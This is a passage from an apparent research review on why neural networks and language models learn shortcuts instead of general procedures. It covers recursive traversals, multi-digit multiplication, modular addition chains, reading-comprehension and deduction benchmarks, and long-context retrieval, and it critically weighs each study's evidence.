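To find out where the difficulty began, the team trained networks to carry out only one, two or three steps of a traversal and mark the rest as unfinished. They then copied the activity of individual attention heads from one run into another to see which heads mattered most. The important heads were those that wrote out values and those that kept track of brackets.

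The networks learned tricks that worked for a particular number of steps. In a two-step inorder task, a network could finish copying a left subtree and then fetch the top value from the start of the bracketed expression. With three steps, there was more than one possible value to fetch, and the network also had to use its earlier output. The team concludes that the networks handle a fixed number of bracket levels and have no general way of counting them. The team bases this conclusion on the most important attention heads and doesn't reconstruct the complete mechanism.

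### Greater depth and greater length

In the binary successor task, the input can get longer without increasing the recursion depth. For example, a 40-digit binary number that ends in 0 needs only one call to the successor function. In many other tasks, length and depth increase together, so either could cause a drop in accuracy.

He (2025), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, varied them separately. He trained a GPT-2 model to work out whether expressions made of AND, OR and NOT are true. Length is the number of operators, and depth is the number of levels of nesting. Three operators that each contain the next have a depth of three, but an AND that joins two simple expressions has three operators and a depth of only two. The training expressions had at most five operators, and guessing would give about 50% accuracy. This table shows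 the percentage of correct answers for some of the lengths tested:

| Depth | 5 operators | 6 operators | 7 operators | 10 operators | 13 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 62 | 56 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 54 | 58 |
| 7 | – | – | 48 | 51 | 52 |

At a given length, accuracy fell towards 50% as depth increased. At a given depth, it dropped just beyond the training length and then varied without a clear trend. He reports an average correlation with accuracy of −0.92 for depth and −0.21 for length, and concludes that depth is by far the harder problem.

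The correlations probably exaggerate the difference. Each correlation for depth uses only three or four values, and a correlation does not measure how far accuracy drops. At a depth of four, which the model had seen in training, accuracy fell from 100% to 70% when expressions grew from five operators to seven. Extra length alone therefore reduced accuracy, though only extra depth reduced it to the level of guessing.

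He argues that each layer can resolve only one level of nesting, so the number of layers limits the depth a model can handle. Some of the evidence supports this. When he read a provisional answer after each layer, the correct answer appeared in later layers for deeper expressions, and adding an operator without adding depth made almost no difference. But models with four and eight layers differed by at most one percentage point at every depth up to ten. If the number of layers had been the limit, the eight-layer model should have handled deeper expressions. It seems more likely that both models had learned something that worked only at the depths in their training data.

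Experiments on nested plans in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also point to the training data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained 120 small networks from scratch with maximum training depths of two, four, six or eight. In the 114 runs that learned their training depths, the depth a network could handle in one go increased with the depth it had trained on. Beyond that limit, its success rate was at most 4%.

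### Recursion in larger language models

The gap between the two traversals also appears in GPT-4, a much larger model whose earlier training had included traversals. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's first attempts at inorder traversal were correct for 70% of trees at depth three, 50% at depth five and 15% at depth six. Its preorder answers were all correct at depths three to five. Both traversals take the same tree as input and output the same values, so length alone cannot explain the inorder errors. The scores are all multiples of 5%, so each is probably based on about 20 trees.

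Asking GPT-4 to write out every step lowered its accuracy on deeper trees. At depth five, its inorder accuracy fell from 50% to 10%. A typical mistake by both GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 was to put the root value before the left subtree, which turns an inorder step into a preorder one.

In *HiBench* (2025), GPT-4 scored 79 on preorder traversal and 54 on inorder. In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025), the newer GPT-4.1 scored at least 98% on inorder traversal with each of five prompting methods, and 100% on preorder. So not every large model fails at inorder traversal as the two-layer network did, at least on trees of the kind in that benchmark. But traversals are a standard topic in programming courses, so a good score could come from familiarity with them.

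Models still struggle with less familiar nested tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested 11 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on nested tool calls, in which each call needs the result of the one inside it. Eight models solved 1% to 15% of eight-level problems when given all the levels at once, and 43% to 99% when given one level at a time. The other three stayed at 6% or below and had already made many mistakes with only two levels. As with the successor function, most of these models were much more reliable at doing a single step than at combining several.

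Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, do better when they can deal with functions one after another. In *Playing Psychic* (2026), R1 and QwQ lost little accuracy when short Python functions were chained together, but they had more difficulty filling in missing code based on distant parts of a program. They passed the wrong values between functions or repeated themselves until they ran out of space.

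*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) also finds that models understand formal rules better than they carry them out, and lists recursion depth among the causes. Its example is a string of *n* letters *a* followed by *n* letters *b*, which gets longer with every added level. Solutions to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi also get longer with depth, since each extra disc adds a level of recursion and roughly doubles the number of moves. Errors on such tasks could therefore come from the depth, the length or both.

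## Training on arithmetic: multi-digit multiplication

Long multiplication, like structural recursion, is a chain of easy steps. Some digits of the answer need far fewer steps than others, so which digits a network gets right is a clue to how it produced the answer.

To multiply 47 by 86, work through the columns from right to left:

- Units: 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
- Tens: 4 × 6 and 7 × 8 add up to 80, and the carry makes 84. Write 4 and carry 8.
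- Hundreds: 4 × 8 = 32, and the carry makes 40. Write 0 and carry 4.
- Thousands: no products remain, so write the carry, 4.

The answer is 4042. To put this in symbols, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a_i and b_j. For column k:

s_k = the sum of all products a_i b_j with i + j = k

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10

r_k = ⌊(s_k + r_{k−1}) / 10⌋

Here s_k is the sum of the column's partial products, c_k is the digit to write and r_k is the carry, which starts at zero. "Mod 10" keeps only the last digit of a number, and the third line removes that digit.

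In 47 × 86 = 4042, the last digit of the answer depends only on the 7 and the 6, while the tens digit depends on all four input digits. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products in its own column and a carry from six products in the columns to its right. Carries in such problems can exceed 30, whereas adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1.

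### Digits that a network can guess

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, used a measure called relative information gain to predict which digits a network could get right without doing the whole calculation. For an output digit Y and a set of input digits X, it is

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures in bits how uncertain the digit is before X is known. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. A gain of 0 means the input digits give no information about Y, and a gain of 1 means they determine it completely.

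If the last digits of two factors are random, the last digit of their product has about 3.03 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that one factor ends in 7 still leaves all ten digits possible, but a factor ending in 5 leaves only 0 and 5, and a factor ending in 0 leaves only 0. On average, knowing one factor's last digit leaves about 2.36 bits, a gain of 0.22 as a fraction of the original uncertainty. Knowing both last digits determines the last digit of the product, so the gain is 1.

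For two four-digit numbers, the gains include the following:

| Output digit | Known input digits | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Both last digits | 1.000 |
| Second from the right | Both last digits | 0.101 |
| Second from the left | Both first digits | 0.088 |
| First | Both first digits | 0.793 |

Dziri and colleagues list no pair of input digits with a gain above 0.01 for the answer's four middle digits. They expected networks to learn the easy connections at both ends of the answer, and the models they tested did get the first and last digits right much more often than the whole answer.

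Multiplying the last digits of two numbers always gives the correct last digit of their product. This is also the first step of long multiplication, so a correct last digit does not indicate a shortcut. Predicting the product's first digit from the first digits of the two numbers is a statistical shortcut, because they only narrow down the answer. A number in the forties times a number in the eighties lies between 3200 and 4361, so its first digit could be 3 or 4. A network that multiplied 40 by 80 would choose 3, which is wrong for 47 × 86 = 4042.

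Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, measured such rules more directly. They set all but a few input digits to zero, multiplied the resulting numbers, and counted how often this gave the right output digit. They also fine-tuned two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiplications of three- to five-digit numbers. The models' accuracy was above 95% for the first and last output digits and fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, in the middle. It was high where a few input digits were enough to get the output digit right.

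Deng and colleagues conclude that the models learn a series of increasingly complicated shortcuts and never learn the algorithm. The accuracy pattern fits this conclusion, but it would also fit a network that was partway through learning long multiplication, because the middle digits require the most work in that method too.

Information gain also fails to predict which digits are easy for some models. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, gave the open models Llama 2 and Mistral two worked examples and then a new multiplication. On problems with two five-digit numbers, the larger Llama 2 model gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. The probability for the last digit rose to 0.43 when the team supplied all the earlier digits, even though they aren't needed to calculate it.

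They suggest that the models round the numbers, for example treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400, which would explain why the models do well on the first digits. At the last digit of that problem, the models most often ended the answer too early, so some of the errors may come from failing to track its length. Each average covers only ten problems. Still, a general language model may not have learned to produce a digit even when that digit depends on just two inputs.

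### GPT-3 on larger problems

The experiments in *Faith and Fate* date from the first half of 2023, so the models are now several generations old. Without training on the task, GPT-4 solved 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers, and ChatGPT solved 55%. Dziri and colleagues wanted to know whether more training would fix the errors.

"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) generated every multiplication problem up to three by three digits and four by two digits, about 1.8 million in total. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80% of the problems and their answers, and held out 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The model was nearly perfect on test problems of the sizes used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

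The near-perfect score may partly reflect memorization. If the team split the problems at random, about 80% of the three-by-three-digit test problems also appeared in training with the two numbers swapped, so the model could have answered many of them by remembering the product and ignoring the order.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on scratchpads that showed the steps of long multiplication. For 47 × 86, the scratchpad works out 47 × 6 = 282 digit by digit, then 47 × 8 = 376, and finally adds 282 and 3760. The training problems went up to three by two digits. The model again did almost perfectly on those sizes and failed on larger ones.

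This second failure is stronger evidence that the model had not learned a general procedure. A larger problem needs more steps, but the model had practised each kind of step thousands of times. However, the written solutions also get longer, so unfamiliar positions and accumulated mistakes could have contributed to the failure.

Neural networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, an effect known as grokking. To look for it, the team trained GPT-3 for 60 passes through the questions and answers, which cost $50,000, and for 40 passes through the scratchpads, which cost $40,000. Accuracy on larger problems did not improve in either case. The team acknowledges that even longer training might have changed this.

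Another possible cause was that GPT-3's tokens can contain several digits. The team therefore trained GPT2-XL from scratch on 90 million problems of up to four by four digits, with one token per digit. It failed even on three-by-three-digit problems, which were within its training range. Using one token per digit was therefore not enough to make multiplication learnable, but because the model failed at sizes it was trained on, the experiment can't show how much tokenisation matters at larger ones.

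### Matching steps to the training data

Dziri and colleagues also tried to explain the correct answers. They represented each calculation as a graph whose nodes are numbers, with arrows from the inputs of each operation to its result. The subgraph leading up to a number contains everything needed to compute it. For example, the subgraph for 47 × 6 = 282 contains the digits 4, 7 and 6, the products and the carry. The same subgraph appears in the graph for 47 × 26.

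"Faith and Fate" counted how often the subgraphs (connected sets of steps) in a model's written work had appeared in its training data. Matches were more common when the final answer was correct, both in multiplication and in a task about choosing numbers from a list. The paper takes this as evidence that models match familiar pieces of calculations instead of learning a general procedure.

The comparison shows only a correlation. Dziri and colleagues did not test whether removing particular subgraphs from the training data made the model fail on problems that needed them. They also had no access to the model's activations, which they acknowledge limits them to correlations between the model's output and the text before it.

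Some of the difference may come from the counting method. The training calculations contain no mistakes, so a subgraph with a wrong number cannot match any of them. When a model gets a problem wrong, its written work usually contains a wrong number. Wrong answers would therefore have fewer matches even if the model was following a general procedure and making random mistakes.

A number in a model's written work can be wrong because the model made a mistake at that step, or because it correctly used a wrong number from an earlier step. The second type of error was usually more common, which suggests that the models could do most single steps but often failed to get through a whole calculation. The team also gives a mathematical argument about how such errors compound.

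Some answers did not seem to come from the written steps. On four-by-two-digit problems, which were larger than those in the scratchpad training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed written work with at least one error. Dziri and colleagues suggest that many of these products were in GPT-3's original training data and the model had memorized them. The percentage applies only to correct answers, which were uncommon at this size. The researchers also counted any written number missing from the standard calculation as an error, so some of the errors may have been harmless departures from the expected layout.

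The finding is a reason not to assume that a correct answer came from the steps written above it, but it doesn't show which rule produced the answer.

### Failure without any change in size

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained and tested small networks only on multiplications of two four-digit numbers, so the experiment does not measure length generalisation. The networks had two layers with four attention heads each, were trained on 80,800 examples, and produced their answers from right to left.

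A network trained in the ordinary way on questions and answers got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. Accuracy was no higher on the training examples or with a 12-layer network. As with inorder traversal, the networks failed to learn the task even at the size they were trained on.

The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy, without writing out any steps, when the team changed how it was trained. At first, each example included the written steps of the calculation. After every pass through the data, the team removed eight tokens of these steps, starting from the left, until only the question and answer remained. Two layers are therefore enough to represent the calculation, but ordinary training does not find the right solution.

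Bai and colleagues tracked each digit separately during training. Under ordinary training, the network quickly learned the first digit and the last two. It later learned the third digit from the right, but never the four digits between that and the first.

Relative information gain predicts only part of this order. The network learned the third digit from the right but not the second from the left, even though the second from the left is easier to guess from two input digits. This is probably because the third digit from the right depends on only six partial products, including those that produce its carry, so a network can learn to compute it exactly. The second digit from the left depends on carries from almost the entire calculation.

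To examine what the two networks had learned, the team also changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In the successful network, the middle output digits responded to all the input digits they should depend on, but in the ordinary network they responded to only some of them. A probe could also recover the running sum in each column (the partial products plus the carry) much more accurately from the successful network. For 47 × 86, the running sums are 42, 84, 40 and 4.

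Attention patterns suggest how the successful network does this. Heads in the first layer attend to pairs of digits, and the network stores information about their products at various positions. Heads in the second layer then collect the products needed for the next digit of the answer.

To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues went back to ordinary training and added a second objective, which was to predict the running sum at every output digit from the output of two attention heads. The two-layer network then got 99% of answers right without written steps.

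This experiment is much stronger evidence about the cause than the correlation in *Faith and Fate*, because the team changed the training objective and the failure disappeared. It shows that the network can learn the missing quantity when trained on it directly. It doesn't explain exactly why ordinary training gets stuck, and the remedy requires knowing the right intermediate quantity in advance. The failure is also not universal, since Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% with ordinary fine-tuning.

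Putting a space between the digits, a much smaller change to the task, can also help. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer networks on a million four-by-four-digit problems and found that the spaces raised the share of correct answers from 1% to 89%, without any written steps. They suggest that each space gives the network a place to prepare the next digit, separate from the place where it represents the previous one.

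The comparison includes only one run without spaces, and the other two runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%. Deng and colleagues also put spaces between digits, but their models still did badly on the middle digits. They used at most 64,800 training examples, and depending on how the models split text into tokens, a space may not have had its own position.

In the successful networks with spaces, Satariyan and colleagues found information about the carry at the space before each digit. For one middle digit, they replaced the hidden vector at the space before it with one from a problem with the same column sum but a different carry. In up to 84% of cases, the network then wrote the digit that the new carry implied. The networks' remaining errors were nearly always off by one, as a slightly wrong carry would produce.

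Yet these networks also learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last. Since a collection of shortcuts and a calculation that uses carries both produce this pattern partway through training, the order in which a network learns the digits doesn't show which method it uses.

Satariyan and colleagues tested only four-digit numbers, so a network that uses carries for these could still fail on longer ones. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, attributes the difficulty to writing the numbers in a single line, although Transformers in his experiments also failed on longer numbers laid out as a grid.

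### Chains of additions and subtractions

A simpler kind of arithmetic gives a clearer example of a shortcut. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch to solve short chains of additions and subtractions without writing intermediate steps. In a typical problem, a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, and the model has to give c, which is 9. All calculations are modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts and every number stays small. Training problems had one to five steps.

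When the equations always appeared in the order of the calculation, the Transformer solved every test problem of up to five steps. It also carried a rule over to somewhat longer problems, solving 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven.

The team found good evidence that this model worked step by step. When they altered hidden vectors, the effects moved from one equation to the next in successive layers. The model failed completely when they limited each token's attention to about one equation's worth of text, but it recovered quickly once tokens could attend to the previous equation.

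The team then shuffled the equations in the training data. Accuracy on five-step problems dropped to about 40%, even though the model had trained on problems of that length. The errors depended heavily on how often a problem subtracted a variable, as in b = 3 − a. This table shows the percentage of correct answers when the test equations were in their natural order:

| Steps | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
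|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The likely shortcut is to add all the signed numbers at once. In the example above, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the correct answer, 9, regardless of the order of the equations. But if the second equation is b = 3 − a, then b is −5 and c is −1, or 22 modulo 23. A model that treats 3 − a as a − 3 would still answer 9.

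This rule works for some of the problems the model saw in training and fails for others of the same length. In the training and test data, each equation after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems never subtracted one. The overall score of about 40% therefore combines high accuracy on those problems with poor accuracy on most of the rest.

A plot of accuracy against length would be misleading because longer chains tend to subtract more variables. In problems that subtracted no variables, accuracy was still 92% at five steps, so most of the decline came from the kinds of equations in longer problems rather than the number of steps.

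For the model trained on equations in a fixed order, accuracy on seven-step problems changed only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, so subtracting a variable is not too hard for a Transformer of this size. The paper still counts this model's method as a shortcut because it relies on each equation using the result of the one before. That is reasonable if the intended task includes equations in any order. However, this model computes the right intermediate results and fails because it depends on a fixed layout, while the other model appears to fail because it skips those results.

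The team found a similar weakness in four large language models from 2024 when the models had to answer three-step problems without writing out the steps. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, whatever the order of the equations. Its accuracy was higher than 30% on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables. These results fit the same shortcut, but the team could not examine GPT-4o's hidden vectors or training data, and subtracting a variable could instead be a harder step to do without writing it out.

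## Reading comprehension and deduction from text

A passage of ordinary English often contains easy clues to an answer, such as a repeated word or the only date in a paragraph. Researchers first showed how much models relied on these clues by altering passages in ways that should not affect a careful reader. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to paragraphs from SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model answered "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

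Researchers also tested models by removing information from the questions and passages. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, found that models could answer many questions without the whole question or passage. Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) shuffled the sentences in SQuAD passages, and the score of BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, dropped by only about 1.2%. This result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the Jeff Dean error, because the answer to a SQuAD question usually depends on a single sentence, which a careful reader could also find in a shuffled passage.

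### Paired easy and hard questions

These tests showed that models used unreliable clues, but not why they had learned to. To find out, Lai and colleagues turned SQuAD questions into pairs, each with an easy version that a trick could solve and a hard version that required recognising a paraphrase. They built one set of pairs for each of two tricks:

- Question-word matching means picking the only person for a "who" question or the only date for a "when" question. The hard version has at least two candidates. The easy version leaves out the sentences that contain the wrong ones.
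- Simple matching means finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The hard version contains only a paraphrase of that sentence. The easy version contains both the paraphrase and the original.

The first set has 7,072 pairs and the second 8,514. The team produced paraphrases by machine-translating sentences from English into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

They checked 20 pairs from each training set by hand. Of these 80 questions, 76 were answerable, and bad paraphrases made the other four unanswerable. The shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 easy questions, and 30 of the 36 answerable hard questions required recognising a paraphrase. About one in six answerable hard questions was easier than intended, which probably makes the measured difference between the versions too small.

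The hard passages are longer than the easy ones in the first set and one sentence shorter in the second. The results were similar for both sets, so passage length is unlikely to explain them.

Lai and colleagues varied the share of easy questions in the training data from 0% to 90% and trained each model five times at every setting. One of the models was BiDAF, an older recurrent network with attention. On the first set, its F1 score on hard questions fell from 69% with no easy training questions to 55% with 90% easy ones. BERT scored higher overall but showed the same trend. Scores on easy questions changed little.

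One test question asks when Luther graduated. The passage says he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. After training only on hard questions, BiDAF tended to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. When more than 70% of its training questions were easy, it used only the fact that "when" calls for a date.

Lai and colleagues conclude that a high share of easy questions keeps models from learning the harder skill. But the easy questions replaced hard ones, so the models also had fewer hard questions to learn from. When 90% of the questions were easy, only about 630 of the 6,306 training questions in the first set were hard. Training a model on those 630 alone would show how much of the drop came from having too few hard questions and how much from the presence of easy ones.

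Their other experiments help explain why BERT relies on the tricks by showing that they take less training and less capacity to learn. BERT reached an F1 score of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps when they were all easy, and after 350 when they were all hard. When the team limited how many numbers from BERT's last layer could contribute to the answer, 96 were enough for a score of 91% on the easy questions, but the hard questions needed 384.

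When the training data mixed easy and hard questions, the models improved on the easy ones first. With 90% easy questions, BiDAF's score on the easy test questions rose quickly to about 85%, while its score on the hard ones barely changed over the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues suggest that the few remaining errors did little to change the model's method. The all-ones numbers in the binary successor task were a more extreme case of this.

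### Deduction from facts and rules

In SQuAD, it is hard to say exactly what a model should compute. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li et al., 2022) avoided this difficulty with SimpleLogic, a set of short deduction problems in fixed-format English. A problem might state that Alice is smart and cautious, that anyone smart is evil, and that anyone evil and cautious is sad. The model must determine whether it follows that Alice is sad.

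It follows in two steps. The first rule shows that Alice is evil, and the second then shows that she is sad. Applying rules to known facts until nothing new follows is called forward chaining. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules. A rule has one to three conditions, and a problem needs at most six steps. The adjectives' ordinary meanings don't matter, so a model needs no outside knowledge.

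Zhang and colleagues prove that BERT can represent the correct method. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer sorts the text into facts and rules and each later layer applies the rules once. A network with *n* layers built this way solves every problem in the set that needs at most *n* − 2 steps. They also programmed the 12-layer version, which solved all problems of up to ten steps. The proof does not show that training will find such weights.

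To train BERT, the team needed a way to generate problems. Choosing uniformly from all possible problems would not have worked, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They therefore used two other methods:

- In the rules-first method, a program picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and then works out the answer.
- In the labels-first method, it decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice and then picks facts and rules that fit.

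Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. For each one, the team generated 80,000 problems at each depth from zero to six steps, 560,000 in total, and set some aside for testing. They also trained BERT on a mixture of the two kinds and tested it on labels-first problems that they had changed slightly so that there were more ways to prove a conclusion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the number of steps:

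| Training problems | Test problems | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
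| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, more proofs | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The method used to generate a problem doesn't affect its correct answer, so a network that had learned forward chaining should do equally well on both kinds. But BERT did well only on problems like those it had trained on. Training on the mixture did not solve this. Accuracy on six-step problems still fell to 55.2% after the small change to the generator, when guessing would get about half right.

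The number of steps alone does not explain the second row, which looks like a failure on deeper problems, because the model had trained on problems of up to six steps and solved 95.5% of the six-step problems generated rules first. It explains the fourth row even less well, because accuracy there rises from 53.0% at two steps to 69.2% at six.

### Cues that come from logic itself

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical shortcuts, including one based on the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a new conclusion provable but never makes a provable one unprovable, so a conclusion is more likely to follow when there are more rules. Among the rules-first problems, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

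This correlation appeared with both ways of generating problems and under uniform sampling, although its exact form differed. Other cues include the number of facts and the average number of adjectives per statement. Both rules and facts count as statements, and each fact counts as one adjective. A high average makes "true" less likely, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one.

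To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced set of rules-first problems, in which half of the answers were "true" and half "false" for every number of rules up to 80. BERT trained on the original problems solved 95.5% of the original six-step problems but only 88.3% of the balanced ones. The team concludes that only a reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop.

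Their conclusion is a little too strong. BERT trained on the balanced problems also did worse on the balanced six-step problems than on the original ones, scoring 94.4% compared with 97.0%. So the balanced set is somewhat harder even for a model that could not have learned this cue, and this extra difficulty may account for about a third of the 7.2-point drop.

Removing the number of rules as a cue from the training data raised BERT's accuracy on six-step labels-first problems, which it had not been trained on, from 57.3% to 68.1%. This is better evidence for the shortcut explanation. Accuracy was still far below the score on familiar problems, so the number of rules can be only part of what BERT had learned to use.

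Removing more cues together quickly increases the number of problems a researcher has to generate. Of the rules-first problems with 15 facts and an average of about 2.7 adjectives per statement, 97.5% are true. To balance them, a researcher has to keep the 2.5% that are false and an equal number of true ones. That is 5% of the total, so a full-sized dataset requires generating 20 times as many problems. If the number of rules is also fixed at 58, 99.1% are true and the factor rises to about 56. Some combinations are probably even more lopsided, and a model may use cues that nobody has thought of.

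This difficulty arises from generating problems at random and discarding most of them. A generator could instead make pairs of problems with the same numbers of facts, rules and conditions but opposite answers, much as Lai and colleagues paired their questions. That would balance all three cues at once, but the pairs could contain other regularities for a model to learn. The finding is therefore strong evidence that random examples are a poor way to teach deduction to a network like BERT, but weaker evidence that no dataset could teach it.

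### Sentence patterns in newer models

Newer language models can also rely on the form of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in, was written in its own pattern of parts of speech. The model with 13 billion parameters completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in another type's pattern. It still got 93% right when the team kept the usual pattern but replaced words with their opposites.

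The drop from 94% to 40% is weaker evidence of a failure than it looks. The team deliberately used neutral wording, such as "X has an association with Y", so the pattern may have been the best clue to which fact was intended, and a sensible reader would have used it too. The result with opposite words is better evidence that the model was no longer using what the prompt meant.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models without this fine-tuning. On a tweet sentiment task, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 85% with reworded versions of the task's usual prompts and 48% with prompts in patterns from other tasks. Llama 4 Maverick's score did not drop, but it was already low, at 33% with both kinds of prompt. The inputs did not get longer in any of these tests.

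### Finding evidence in long passages

A common test of long inputs hides one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text, the "haystack", and then asks about it. The question often repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle by matching words. To prevent this, *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that share almost no words with the needle. For example, the needle might mention that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to answer.

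GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models' scores fell by more than half. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

On questions that needed one such link, Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 56.2% at 32,000 tokens. When Modarressi and colleagues restored some word overlap between the question and the evidence, it scored 93.1% at the same length. Llama could therefore find and use the needle among 32,000 tokens when the question shared words with it.

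Of the long-passage tests discussed here, this one comes closest to showing a shortcut that fails with length. But it differs from the parity case, in which the networks counted correctly only within a familiar range. The shortcut here is matching words, which doesn't help in a text of any length if there are no words to match. The models could answer such questions in short texts because they could also connect the opera house with Dresden, and this ability became unreliable in longer texts.

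Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, which has more trouble picking out the evidence among many tokens when no shared word marks it. This resembles the retrieval failures in the flip-flop task. The decline could occur even if the models had not learned to treat word overlap as a substitute for meaning. Adding an irrelevant sentence that shares words with the question, as Jia and Liang did, is a better test for that shortcut. When Modarressi's team tried this, the models did even worse, which suggests that word overlap can mislead them as well as help them.

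*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small open models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a more conventional question-answering task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
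| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

Both models' NoLiMa scores fell by more than half between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, while their QA-1 scores fell by only about a ninth. This fits the idea that length does more harm when there is less word overlap. It is weaker evidence than the Llama comparison because the two tasks differ in other ways and NoLiMa was already much harder at 4,000 tokens.

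The paper's method adjusts the model's positional encoding according to the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The gain in percentage points was larger on the shorter texts, so the method seems to help the model find evidence at any length rather than specifically remove the effect of a longer text.

A model that answers a NoLiMa question incorrectly may have missed the needle, or found it but failed to connect it with the question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) separates these errors by requiring models to cite their evidence in texts of 10,000 to a million characters. It attributes the errors mainly to models failing to find the evidence. Some of its texts state the fact that links the needle to the question, and others state a false version of that fact, so the test can distinguish whether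 a model is using the text or what it already knew.

### When the model can repeat the evidence

A model that finds the relevant evidence in a text may still fail to answer correctly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems. They also included a simple task that gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word.

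Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly from inputs of 30,000 tokens, about as many as from short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2%. However, a model that can recite a passage on request may not retrieve the same information while solving the problem.

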